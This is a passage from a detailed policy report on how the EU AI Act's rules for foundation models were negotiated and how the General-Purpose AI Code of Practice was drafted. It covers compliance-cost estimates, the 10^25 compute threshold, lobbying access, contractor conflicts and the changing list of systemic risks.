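On 26 November, the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) appealed to Macron, Italy's prime minister Giorgia Meloni and Germany's chancellor Olaf Scholz. Two days later, a group of AI experts told the German government that a weakened or failed AI Act would be "a historic failure", according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The campaign group Control AI published a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. According to Davies's *The new EU AI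 Act is under threat from lobbyists* (2023), more than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models, and over 80% wanted the companies that make AI models to be liable for damage. Governments could cite the poll to defend regulation, but it gave them no basis for choosing between Article 28b and a lighter set of binding rules.

As a compromise, the Mozilla Foundation suggested a tiered system with exceptions, so that a small company or non-profit releasing an open-source model could ask the authorities to waive some duties.

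### What compliance would cost

The three governments and their companies said that binding rules would hold back European innovation. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published shortly before the last trilogue, estimated the cost of the extra evaluations, documentation and quality management required under Article 28b, the strictest version of the rules under discussion.

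| Training compute (operations) | Investment needed per model | Compliance cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 | €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest of these models, the estimate included about €362,500 for a team of five to run internal tests for three months, €101,000 for external evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The Future Society assumed San Francisco salaries and allowed for the chance of a model failing its first external evaluation.

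The percentages are probably too low. The Future Society divided the costs by the full price of the chips and other hardware, but a developer can use the same chips to train several models. It also left out some of Article 28b's duties, such as those on training data. Even if the true share for a model like GPT-4 were five times as high, it would be only about 1%.

The analysis was less useful against Mistral's complaint. It covered models trained with at least 10^24 operations, and neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha was among the six companies it listed at the lower end of that range. Much of the cost is fixed, so it is a greater burden for a small company. A rough check still supports The Future Society, since the total for one model, about €824,000, is less than 1% of what Mistral raised in its first month. The cost would matter more to a company that released many models, or to a university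 with no investors.

### Who met the officials

The policy groups were competing with companies that saw officials much more often. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose earlier count of lobby meetings went up to January 2023, counted again for that year:

| | Members of Parliament | Senior Commission officials |
|---|---|---|
| All meetings on AI | 277 | 97 |
| With companies and trade associations | 185 (67%) | 84 (87%) |
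| With civil society | About 10% | 12 (12%) |

Only one of the Commission meetings was with academics or a research institute. Google had ten meetings with commissioners or their personal staff, almost as many as all civil society organizations combined.

The figures for Parliament come from Parltrack, which collects Parliament's public data. On 12 October it extracted 51,846 meetings that members had declared, including 12,924 from 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory counted a meeting if its title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, and used public information to sort the lobbyists into categories.

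Like the earlier count, the figures miss meetings that members did not declare, cover all of AI policy, and leave out national governments, which lobbyists would have had to persuade in November. The timing is a bigger problem for studying the trilogue, because 225 of the 277 meetings took place before Parliament's vote in June and the data end a month before the three governments changed position. The table also can't show how often policy research organizations got a meeting, because they could appear under either civil society or research.

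The companies' own papers, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government, show their advantage more clearly. Meta sent governments a 134-page document in the negotiators' four-column format, with "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth column. A group with three people working on the AI Act could not have produced a comparable document. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, which would have weakened one of the policy groups' main demands.

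Corporate Europe Observatory also thought Microsoft had inside information. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the presidency's tiers, Microsoft asked the EU to regulate only the most capable foundation models. Microsoft may have known about the tiers in advance, but The Future Society had publicly proposed tiers two weeks earlier, and Google had suggested a similar limit in September.

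*Byte by byte* claims that the largest technology companies had mostly prevented requirements for foundation models. It was published while the talks were still deadlocked, and the final deal contradicted that conclusion.

### The December compromise

On 27 November another technical meeting ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. By then the Commission had offered a compromise text that avoided the term "foundation model" and focused on particularly powerful general-purpose models. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), the research center that coined "foundation model", reported that Parliament insisted on requirements, the Commission and the Spanish presidency favored two tiers, and France, Germany and Italy still wanted self-regulation.

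The negotiators settled on two tiers of duties, a basic one for all providers of general-purpose models and a stricter one for providers of models with systemic risk. A code of practice would supply the details. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that by the last hours of the final session, the negotiators had moved on to arguing about police use of AI.

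In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer (2024) analyzed the deal from a leaked draft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, but the provider can try to show that it does not. When deciding whether to designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, the Commission can consider the model's size, its test results, the kinds of data it handles and its reach. The draft presumed a large reach once a model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

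The threshold entered the negotiations late. According to Kutterer, the figures under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26, and a prominent research paper from July 2023 had given 10^26 as an example.

### Two models, one on each side of the line

Researchers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, with about two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

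| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | About a thirtieth of the threshold |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times the threshold |

GPT-3, the model whose bias had started much of the debate in 2021, falls well below the threshold, so its provider would have only the basic duties unless the Commission designated the model. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, so the law presumes it has systemic risk. Anyone can download it, but it does not qualify for the open-source exemption.

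This formula gives the amount of training data as much weight as model size. Meta's Llama 3 70B has less than half as many parameters as GPT-3, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated compute is 6.3 × 10^24, roughly 20 times that of GPT-3 but still below the threshold.

### Objections to the threshold

Google's two hypothetical models show that computing power does not measure safety, but The Future Society treated it only as an early indicator of which models deserve a closer look. A developer that has tested its model carefully can use the results to meet its duties. A threshold based on test performance would measure capability more directly. But Google admitted that the tests were immature, and developers would have had good reason to argue about which ones counted. They have less room to argue about compute, which they must calculate anyway to plan their budgets.

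The threshold also becomes outdated. Kutterer noted that small models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones, and expected the measure to "decay over time". The Commission can update the threshold and designate individual models, but these powers only help if it uses them, and singling out one company, which may have a government's support, is harder for officials than applying a number.

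The compute threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. As computing gets cheaper, more companies exceed it with models that are no longer exceptional. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI technical state of play* later proposed a third tier, with a higher compute threshold and extra requirements for models that pose severe systemic risks.

At Stanford, Bommasani and colleagues had proposed two tiers, with the upper one based on a model's demonstrated market impact, so that the strictest duties would fall on widely used models. However, nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, and Google pointed out that a model with few users can still do serious harm. The final Act uses compute as the main criterion but lets the Commission consider market reach too.

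Kutterer's most important criticism was of the wording around the threshold. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, and defines those by comparison with the most advanced models. But most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, such as bias and disinformation, had already appeared in smaller models, so a strict reader could conclude that these risks were not systemic. When the chairs drafted the code of practice, participants disagreed over whether such risks counted as systemic.

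Finally, the threshold of 10^25 operations looked convenient for Mistral and Aleph Alpha, since neither was near it. The Future Society had recommended stricter binding duties from 10^24 operations, but by its own count even that threshold would have covered only American and Chinese companies at the time. The higher threshold mainly gave the two European companies more room to grow before the stricter duties applied. It also made the upper tier very small at first. In December, The Future Society knew of only two companies above 10^25, OpenAI and probably the American start-up Inflection, whereas its September blueprint had counted about ten in the top tier.

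### What each side got

| Proposal | Taken up in the final Act | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society: three tiers, with duties rising with generality | Stricter duties for the most capable models; compute as a stand-in | A separate middle tier; the lower threshold it recommended in December |
| Brakel and Uuk: one class with binding duties and independent assessment | Binding duties in the law; no escape by ruling out high-risk uses; an AI Office | A single class; compulsory independent assessment; checks on customers; access for vetted researchers |
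| Google: no compute threshold, details in a voluntary code | A code for the details; no separate tier for systems "at scale" | Limiting binding rules to high-risk uses; test performance as the main criterion |
| France, Germany and Italy: codes of conduct, model cards, no tiers | A code; documentation that resembles model cards | Self-regulation; a single level of duties; no penalties at first |
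| Bommasani and colleagues: two tiers based on market impact | Two tiers; market reach as one criterion | Market impact as the main criterion; researchers' access to models |

The final Act resembles The Future Society's proposal more than any other non-profit's. The group had a tiered design before the presidency's plan became public, and its cost analysis reached at least some specialists, since Kutterer cites it for the range of thresholds. But researchers elsewhere had suggested a compute threshold in July, and no published document shows where the negotiators got their threshold.

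The same caution applies to Google and the code of practice. In October Google asked for a code that the Commission would organize with industry and outside experts, which is almost exactly what the Act later provided. But the three governments wanted codes too, and the EU had already used them for disinformation. Google also wanted the code to replace binding duties for models, whereas the negotiators attached it to duties that the Commission can enforce with fines.

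## Getting access to the drafting of the code, 2024–2025

The AI Office began organizing the code of practice on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, by opening a public consultation on the code's contents and a call for participants in the drafting. The consultation ran until 18 September, according to a document request by the researcher Gorwa, but applications to take part closed on 25 August. Organizations had less than four weeks to apply, in a month when much of Brussels is on vacation.

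This still gave small non-profits far better access than they had during the trilogue, when outsiders depended on leaks. Anyone the AI Office accepted would receive each draft, comment on it and attend online meetings. Most later complaints were about how useful these rights were when the companies the code was written for could also meet the drafters separately.

### Who could take part

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for different applicants:

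| Applicant | What it had to show |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | Existing or planned operations in the EU; evidence that they met the Act's definition of a provider |
| Downstream providers and industry associations | Existing or planned operations in the EU; a legitimate interest in the code |
| Civil society and rights holders' organizations | A physical presence or establishment in the EU; a legitimate interest; proof that they represented a group the code would affect |
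| Academics, independent experts and organizations with relevant expertise | Publications, research or similar evidence on at least one of the code's topics; no presence in the EU needed |

Every organization also needed an entry in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists. A writers' association can cite its members to prove whom it represents, but a think tank that studies AI risk usually has no members. It could instead apply as an organization with expertise and cite its papers.

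Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals applied to take part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024), and nearly 1,000 people attended the first online plenary on 30 September. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing by Parliament's research service, cites a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 participants for the first round. The AI Office's page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, does not break participants down by type. The closest substitute, an unofficial count by Corporate Europe Observatory, put the number of organizations at nearly 400, and its figures imply that a little over 30 of them were model providers.

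The AI Office also chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs from among the applicants. It looked for expertise in a working group's subject, experience with large consultations, and independence from any financial or other interest that could affect a person's objectivity. Candidates had to declare any interests related to the code. Lacourt, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, adds that the selection aimed for a balance of gender and geography. The posts were unpaid but required work every week from September 2024 to April 2025, which favored people whose employers would give them the time.

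The chairs' main task was to combine everyone else's submissions into a text. The call asked participants to look for common ground but gave them no vote. It promised a code that would reflect their submissions "as far as possible", which left the chairs a lot of freedom.

### How a drafting round worked

Participants could join any of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how companies should identify and assess systemic risk, reduce it by technical means, and manage it internally. Most of what the policy research organizations wanted belonged in these three, so an organization with two people on the subject had to cover several sets of meetings at once.

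In each round the chairs released a draft, discussed it online with the working groups, collected written comments and reported back to a plenary. Researcher Mateus Carvalho later asked the Commission for the comments. His correspondence, published on the document-request website AsktheEU, gives approximate numbers of replies:

| Stage | Start | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | 30 July 2024 | 427 |
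| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 229 general, 150 on risk assessment |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 158 general, 107 on risk assessment |

Both kinds of reply fell by about 30% between the second and third drafts. Fatigue, satisfaction and disillusionment could each explain the decline. The first draft is harder to compare because risk assessment did not yet have a separate form.

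Commenting on that draft involved a lot of work. On the feedback form, also titled *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants gave every measure and sub-measure one of four ratings, from "removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose an indicator for measuring compliance. Each organization could submit only one form, so one contact person had to gather the views of its representatives in all the working groups.

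Participants could write up to 2,000 characters for each answer about transparency and copyright, but only 500, or roughly 80 words, for each answer about the list of systemic risks and about risk assessment. One of the 500-character questions asked how the list should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The short limit helped the chairs, who were volunteers with hundreds of forms to read. It also gave an advantage to groups that could offer exact replacement wording, as the Future of Life Institute had done for the Act in 2022. Participants with a longer argument could attach a document.

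The AI Office kept the replies confidential. This protected companies that discussed their internal practices, but it also prevented participants from answering one another's objections unless the respondents published them.

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, until noon on 28 November. The second draft came out on 19 December, and the working groups met to discuss it in the week of 13 January. Participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), but the working group meetings started only six days after its release.

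The British research institute Chatham House noted that some people who praised the process as inclusive still found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called for a public report on how the process had worked, including which meetings should be open. The speed was a problem for all the groups, but the technical barrier was lower for those like SaferAI and Pour Demain, which already specialized in risk management or model evaluation, than for a writers' association.

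### The workshops for model providers

Model providers could attend the same meetings as everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The AI Office announced this in its original call, on the grounds that Article 56 makes providers the main addressees of the code.

The first provider workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explained that the chairs would ask guiding questions, for instance about the companies' own replies to the consultation. The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to write high-level minutes and share them with everyone in the plenary. Companies could therefore discuss their ideas with the drafters before other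 participants had any text to react to.

Such meetings let developers tell the chairs whether a proposed test was feasible and what it would cost, and developers may have been more candid without hundreds of critics listening. But if a company called a measure impossible, independent evaluators who knew otherwise were not there to object. Detailed minutes would have let other participants respond afterward.

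### What the April 2025 investigation found

At the end of April 2025 two campaign groups published an investigation into who had access to the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, produced with the German group LobbyControl, used interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and confidential lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments. Its main findings on access were:

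- Fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, were on a reported list of those invited to the provider workshops. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- About 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops. According to the investigators' sources, they did not receive the promised minutes either.
- For plenaries and working group meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool called Slido, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten but, sources said, sometimes sidestepped controversial ones.
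- Participants could not unmute themselves or type in a chat during meetings. They could react with emojis, and some could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline to apply sometimes passed before they had received the document under discussion.
- The third draft came almost a month late and without notice.
- Civil society organizations had one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group ARTICLE 19 said the organizers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

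Participants also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of the individuals taking part but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterward.

The share of American companies is weak evidence of favoritism, because American companies make most of the leading models. The number of workshops is stronger evidence. By the end of March, the AI Office's timeline listed a fourth set of workshops for providers, while civil society got only one, when the text was nearly finished.

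### Google, Pour Demain and the Commission on access

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Model providers did make up less than a tenth of the organizations, and on Slido hundreds of other participants could outvote the few dozen companies. But the chairs, rather than a vote, decided what went into the code, and the companies could explain their objections to the chairs directly.

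Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise". The AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given model providers direct access. Farrell was comparing the process with the legal minimum, while the campaign groups judged it against the AI Office's promise of inclusiveness.

The Commission rejected the criticism. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, which reserved a set of workshops for one type of participant. The Commission could more plausibly have defended the unequal access as a consequence of Article 56.

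The investigation is good evidence of how the meetings worked. Official documents confirm that the provider workshops took place, and named participants described the other restrictions in enough detail for the AI Office to correct any mistakes. The claim about the minutes is less certain. Carvalho's correspondence lists five sets of workshop minutes among the Commission's documents, so minutes exist, but participants may not have received them at the time.

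The investigators could not observe the provider workshops, and they quote no chair or vice-chair. They showed that Google and Microsoft had requested changes to the code and that some of those changes appeared in the third draft. Lobbying could explain this, but the chairs may also have had legal doubts or received similar comments from other participants. The confidential feedback forms would help distinguish between these explanations.

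The investigation's choice of sources is also a reason for caution about its larger claim that big technology companies had successfully weakened the code. People who were unhappy with the process had more reason to talk to campaigners. Farrell and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who are both quoted, worked for organizations that wanted a strict code. Their descriptions of the meetings may still be accurate.

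### The contractors and the Ombudsman complaint

The AI Office hired three outside organizations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three had ties to companies that the code would cover:

| Contractor | Reported ties |
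|---|---|
| Wavestone | Helped Microsoft introduce its Copilot AI assistant in French companies; won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024; worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business |
| Intellera | Belonged, since April 2024, to Accenture, which called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia |
| CEPS | Had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who paid €15,000–30,000 a year |

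How serious this was depends on what the contractors did. The AI Office's call described their work as logistical and administrative, but gave "consolidating inputs" as an example. Insiders told the investigators that the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters. Scheduling meetings gives a contractor little power over the text, but condensing hundreds of comments into a few pages can affect which arguments the chairs notice, even unintentionally. The investigation gave no example of a slanted summary.

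Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He still thought the ties could be problematic from a democratic point of view, and thought it important to know whether the contractors had declared them. The EU's financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the work impartially. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not answer the investigators' questions.

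The two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, on 4 June 2025. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that they did so after the Commission failed to answer their follow-up questions. In their complaint, the groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules, Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports. The Commission's tender had excluded bidders with conflicting interests that might harm their performance of the contract.

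The complaint had precedents. In 2020 the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market they would advise on. In a case about a study of EU merger policy, the Commission ended a consultancy's contract while the inquiry was still open, because people might have seen the results as biased. The European Ombudsman (2023) then closed the case. Ending the contract would have had little effect here, since the code came out five weeks after the complaint.

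The complaint has no known published outcome. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* described three ongoing AI inquiries in 2026, none of them about the contractors. One concerned possible gaps between the Act and the code, including on energy reporting. It appears to be the case that began with a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, described in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

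Carvalho also asked for the contract and the contractors' progress reports, eight documents in all. Such records could show whether the consultants mostly arranged meetings or helped decide which comments reached the chairs.

### Who saw the final text before publication

When the AI Office missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, it said it wanted to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", as quoted in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an article by the publishers' association STM. But written comments on the third draft had closed on 30 March, and the AI Office's timeline listed no further round for participants, who spent the next three months waiting for the final version.

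On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a small group of leading US companies had used this period better. They accused the Commission of giving these companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked on the code at The Future Society. Both were well placed to hear what was happening, but they did not name the companies in their article or say how the companies had obtained the text.

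The AI Office presented the main changes to participants at an online plenary on 3 July. The next day Pour Demain, SaferAI, The Future Society and others protested against one of them, the removal of duties to publish safety information. Their letter, the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025), responded to the presentation and asked the chairs to return to the wording of the second or third draft. The letter does not quote any new wording, as one would expect if its signatories had heard a summary but not seen the text.

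After publication, five members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, made a similar accusation in a letter to the Commission. They wrote that most providers had "reportedly received the full text" of the final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). "Reportedly" suggests that they were repeating what others had told them, so their letter may not be independent confirmation. They also described a larger group than Nemitz and Oueslati did. If most providers had the text, European companies may well have been among them, and the division was between providers and everyone else more than between Americans and Europeans.

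The accounts make it likely, but do not prove, that at least some companies saw a late version that other participants did not. The Commission had a reason to show companies the text, since it needed their signatures, but it could easily have shown the other participants the same text. A group that has only heard a presentation may not know which words have changed, so it is less able to object to particular wording than a company with the full draft.

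### Staying or leaving

Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the drafting process on 2 April 2025, three weeks after the third draft. It cited the industry's excessive influence and the lack of safeguards for the right to information. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the code contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to access to reliable information. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that Bruttin also said the organization had not been heard and would not play the useful idiot.

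Other organizations shared the frustration but stayed. A civil society representative who spoke anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory feared that their participation let the AI Office "rubber stamp" the result, but also saw a real risk that even the bare minimum would be weaker without them.

Whether a group should have stayed or left depended partly on what it still had to defend in the text. If Bruttin was right, the third draft contained nothing concrete for Reporters Without Borders to defend. The organization also gave up little formal influence, because it left three days after the deadline for written comments. Its departure attracted press coverage that another feedback form would not have. Pour Demain and The Future Society had spent months arguing for external evaluation, which the companies were still resisting. If they had left, the process would have lost two of the participants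 best prepared to defend it.

Threatening to leave also gave a non-profit much less leverage than it gave a company. If Google or OpenAI refused to sign, the code would apply to fewer of the most capable models, whereas it would lose some legitimacy but could still work as planned if a non-profit left. Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Another anonymous representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was underestimating its position, since the law at that time allowed it to give the code general validity even if the companies refused to sign.

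A group could also criticize the process without leaving it. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure", but was still working on the text in July. Oueslati published the accusation of exclusive access while The Future Society was still taking part, and four days later the organization signed the joint letter to the Commission and the chairs.

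## What civil society asked for in each draft of the code, and what changed

The chairs released three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final text in July. Non-profits, consumer organizations and creators' associations commented on hundreds of details but focused on four demands. They wanted companies to assess a broad range of risks, let outside evaluators test their models, publish their safety documents, and do more to respect copyright. The final text kept the duty to use external evaluators, with exemptions. The duties on publication and copyright became weaker. Risks to fundamental rights were dropped from the main list of risks, and the final text partly restored them.

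In the table, a safety framework is a company's written policy for managing systemic risks, and a safety report describes how the company applied that policy to one model.

| Demand | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final text, 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Six that companies "will treat" as systemic, including "large-scale illegal discrimination" | Five, still including "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Four; discrimination is only "for potential consideration" | The same four, plus a search for others, including risks to "fundamental rights" |
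| External evaluation | "Sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Only if a model may add risk or the company has "insufficient relevant internal expertise" | Required before release, with less room for companies to exempt themselves | Required, with two exemptions |
| Public transparency | Publish frameworks and reports, with redactions | Publish them "at a minimum", or "similar documents" | Publish only "where necessary" | Publish a "summarised version", only where necessary |
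| Copyright | "Make public" how the company respects opt-outs | Publish a summary of the whole copyright policy | Companies are only "encouraged" to publish the summary | Still only "encouraged" |

### The first draft: six risks

The chairs called their first draft "light in detail". The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Companies could choose to add others, such as mass surveillance or environmental damage. The draft left open how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

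Rights groups thought the chairs had the wrong priorities. CDT (2024) objected that the list of risks put discrimination last and covered it only narrowly, although researchers had already documented bias in existing models. It also noted that the list did not cover invasions of privacy or sexually abusive content. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, wanted the list to include "fundamental rights violations at scale". Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, made a similar argument in *EU AI Act*, warning that developers would spend so much effort on the listed dangers that they would neglect risks better supported by recent evidence.

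The draft went further toward meeting the other demands. It required independent testing before release, though the chairs asked participants who should count as a suitable evaluator and when outside testing might do more harm than good. Companies would have to publish their frameworks and reports, leaving out details that could increase risk or reveal trade secrets. They would also have to send each report to the AI Office before making the decision it concerned, such as a release. On copyright, their web crawlers would have to obey robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs may not collect from a website.

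### The second draft: the chairs explain their concessions

The second draft, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), came out five weeks later and was almost twice as long. After many sections, the chairs added notes explaining what they had changed and why. In these notes, they referred to "providers" or "other stakeholders" and did not name any company or non-profit. Because the feedback forms are confidential, the notes are the best public evidence of how comments affected the text.

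The chairs shortened the main list to five risks by including the automation of AI research under loss of human oversight. Discrimination stayed on the list. The first draft had already limited it to large-scale illegal discrimination, and the chairs now also excluded deliberate misuse of a model. They added a second list that included privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Companies had to consider these risks but did not have to treat them as systemic. This gave CDT and its allies a weaker version of some of what they had asked for.

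The AI Office added a box in which it questioned whether the list belonged in the code. The Act's definition of systemic risk applies to every provider, including those that don't sign the code, so the AI Office thought its own guidelines might be a better place for the list.

The chairs reported that some participants wanted stricter rules on external evaluation and others wanted it to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few evaluators and feared that compulsory testing would become "a de facto pre-approval regime". The chairs kept the requirement but limited it to companies that could not show that their model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or that lacked the expertise to assess a risk themselves. The first condition would cover a model with new and dangerous abilities. But the company would judge whether its own evidence was good enough, so it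 could often exempt itself.

The draft went further on testing after release, which few participants had opposed. It proposed legal protection for researchers who tested a model in good faith. Suggested indicators would have given researchers access within 30 days of a request and let them publish their findings after giving the company 60 days' notice.

Providers also complained that publishing safety reports was "overly burdensome" and went beyond the Act. The chairs let them redact more commercial information and publish a model card instead. The chairs also moved the deadline for sending a report to the AI Office from before the release decision to the release itself, because providers worried that an earlier deadline would imply they needed approval. They dropped the rule that companies must send the AI Office the same report they used for their own decisions, after some participants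 argued that it could lead company lawyers to restrict research into systemic risks.

Creators did better in this round. Companies would have to publish a summary of their copyright policy and check datasets obtained from others, in some cases by examining random samples. All but the smaller companies would also have to accept complaints from rights holders about unauthorized use of their works in training. But the ban on crawling pirate websites now covered only "widely known" sites that operated on a commercial scale.

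### The third draft: discrimination becomes optional

The third draft cut the main list to four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It moved illegal discrimination to the optional list in Appendix 1.2. The four main risks appear in the *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample company policy that METR, an evaluation non-profit, based mainly on the draft.

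Of the disputed risks, only discrimination was removed from the main list; privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had never been on it. The chairs also weakened the optional list. The second draft had committed companies to considering every risk on it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explained that companies would now consider these risks only where they were reasonably foreseeable, and assess them further only if they were "specific to the high impact capabilities" of the model. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes companies as "selecting" the risks that deserve more work.

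For each risk on the main list, a company had to define an unacceptable level and have a process for withholding a model whose safeguards were inadequate. These requirements applied to discrimination only if the company selected it. External evaluators had to examine the risks that the company had identified, but were not required to look for others.

The second draft already contained the reasoning behind the change. It listed several considerations for choosing risks, including how fast harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a developer could measure it. Another was a link to the most advanced capabilities, which the third draft made a condition for selecting other risks. The second draft had also tied discrimination to a model's "propensities" (its tendencies) rather than its capabilities, which made discrimination easy to remove under the new test. But loss of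 control also depends partly on tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, which was one of the second draft's examples.

The chairs gave two other reasons. They argued that other parts of the Act and other EU laws dealt better with risks to fundamental rights. They also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used.

The ten-person firm with a recruitment tool shows the problem with relying on other parts of the Act. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the firm must manage risks to applicants' rights. But as CDT pointed out, Article 9 limits this duty to risks the firm can reasonably reduce through its own system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. If the bias comes from OpenAI's model, the firm can do little to remove it. OpenAI would have had to document how it looked for bias in its training data, but the third draft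 did not require it to share that documentation with the firm. A company that built an ordinary chatbot on the same model might not have to assess discrimination at all, because the high-risk rules might not cover its product.

The other laws leave similar gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to rights. Data protection law is more useful, at least for privacy, but CDT noted that regulators still had to decide case by case whether it applied to a model.

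The argument about existing frameworks was weaker. According to the joint letter to the Commission that CDT published, only one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination, and a code based on existing company practice would have the same gaps.

### Two letters and the Act's definition

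Some of the Act's negotiators protested in a letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen that became public on 25 March 2025. They included representatives of the Spanish presidency and of several political groups in Parliament. The joint letter quotes their main argument, that either wide reach or actual or foreseeable harm is enough to make a systemic risk significant, with no extra test of how severe it is.

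In a joint letter, 16 organizations and individuals, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, argued that the third draft made the search for risks optional for model developers and shifted the work onto companies that build products on the models. They also thought the code would be a poor basis for later technical standards because the draft mentioned fundamental rights only for information. They asked the Commission to return the disputed risks to the list of systemic risk types.

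Both letters relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), which has three parts:

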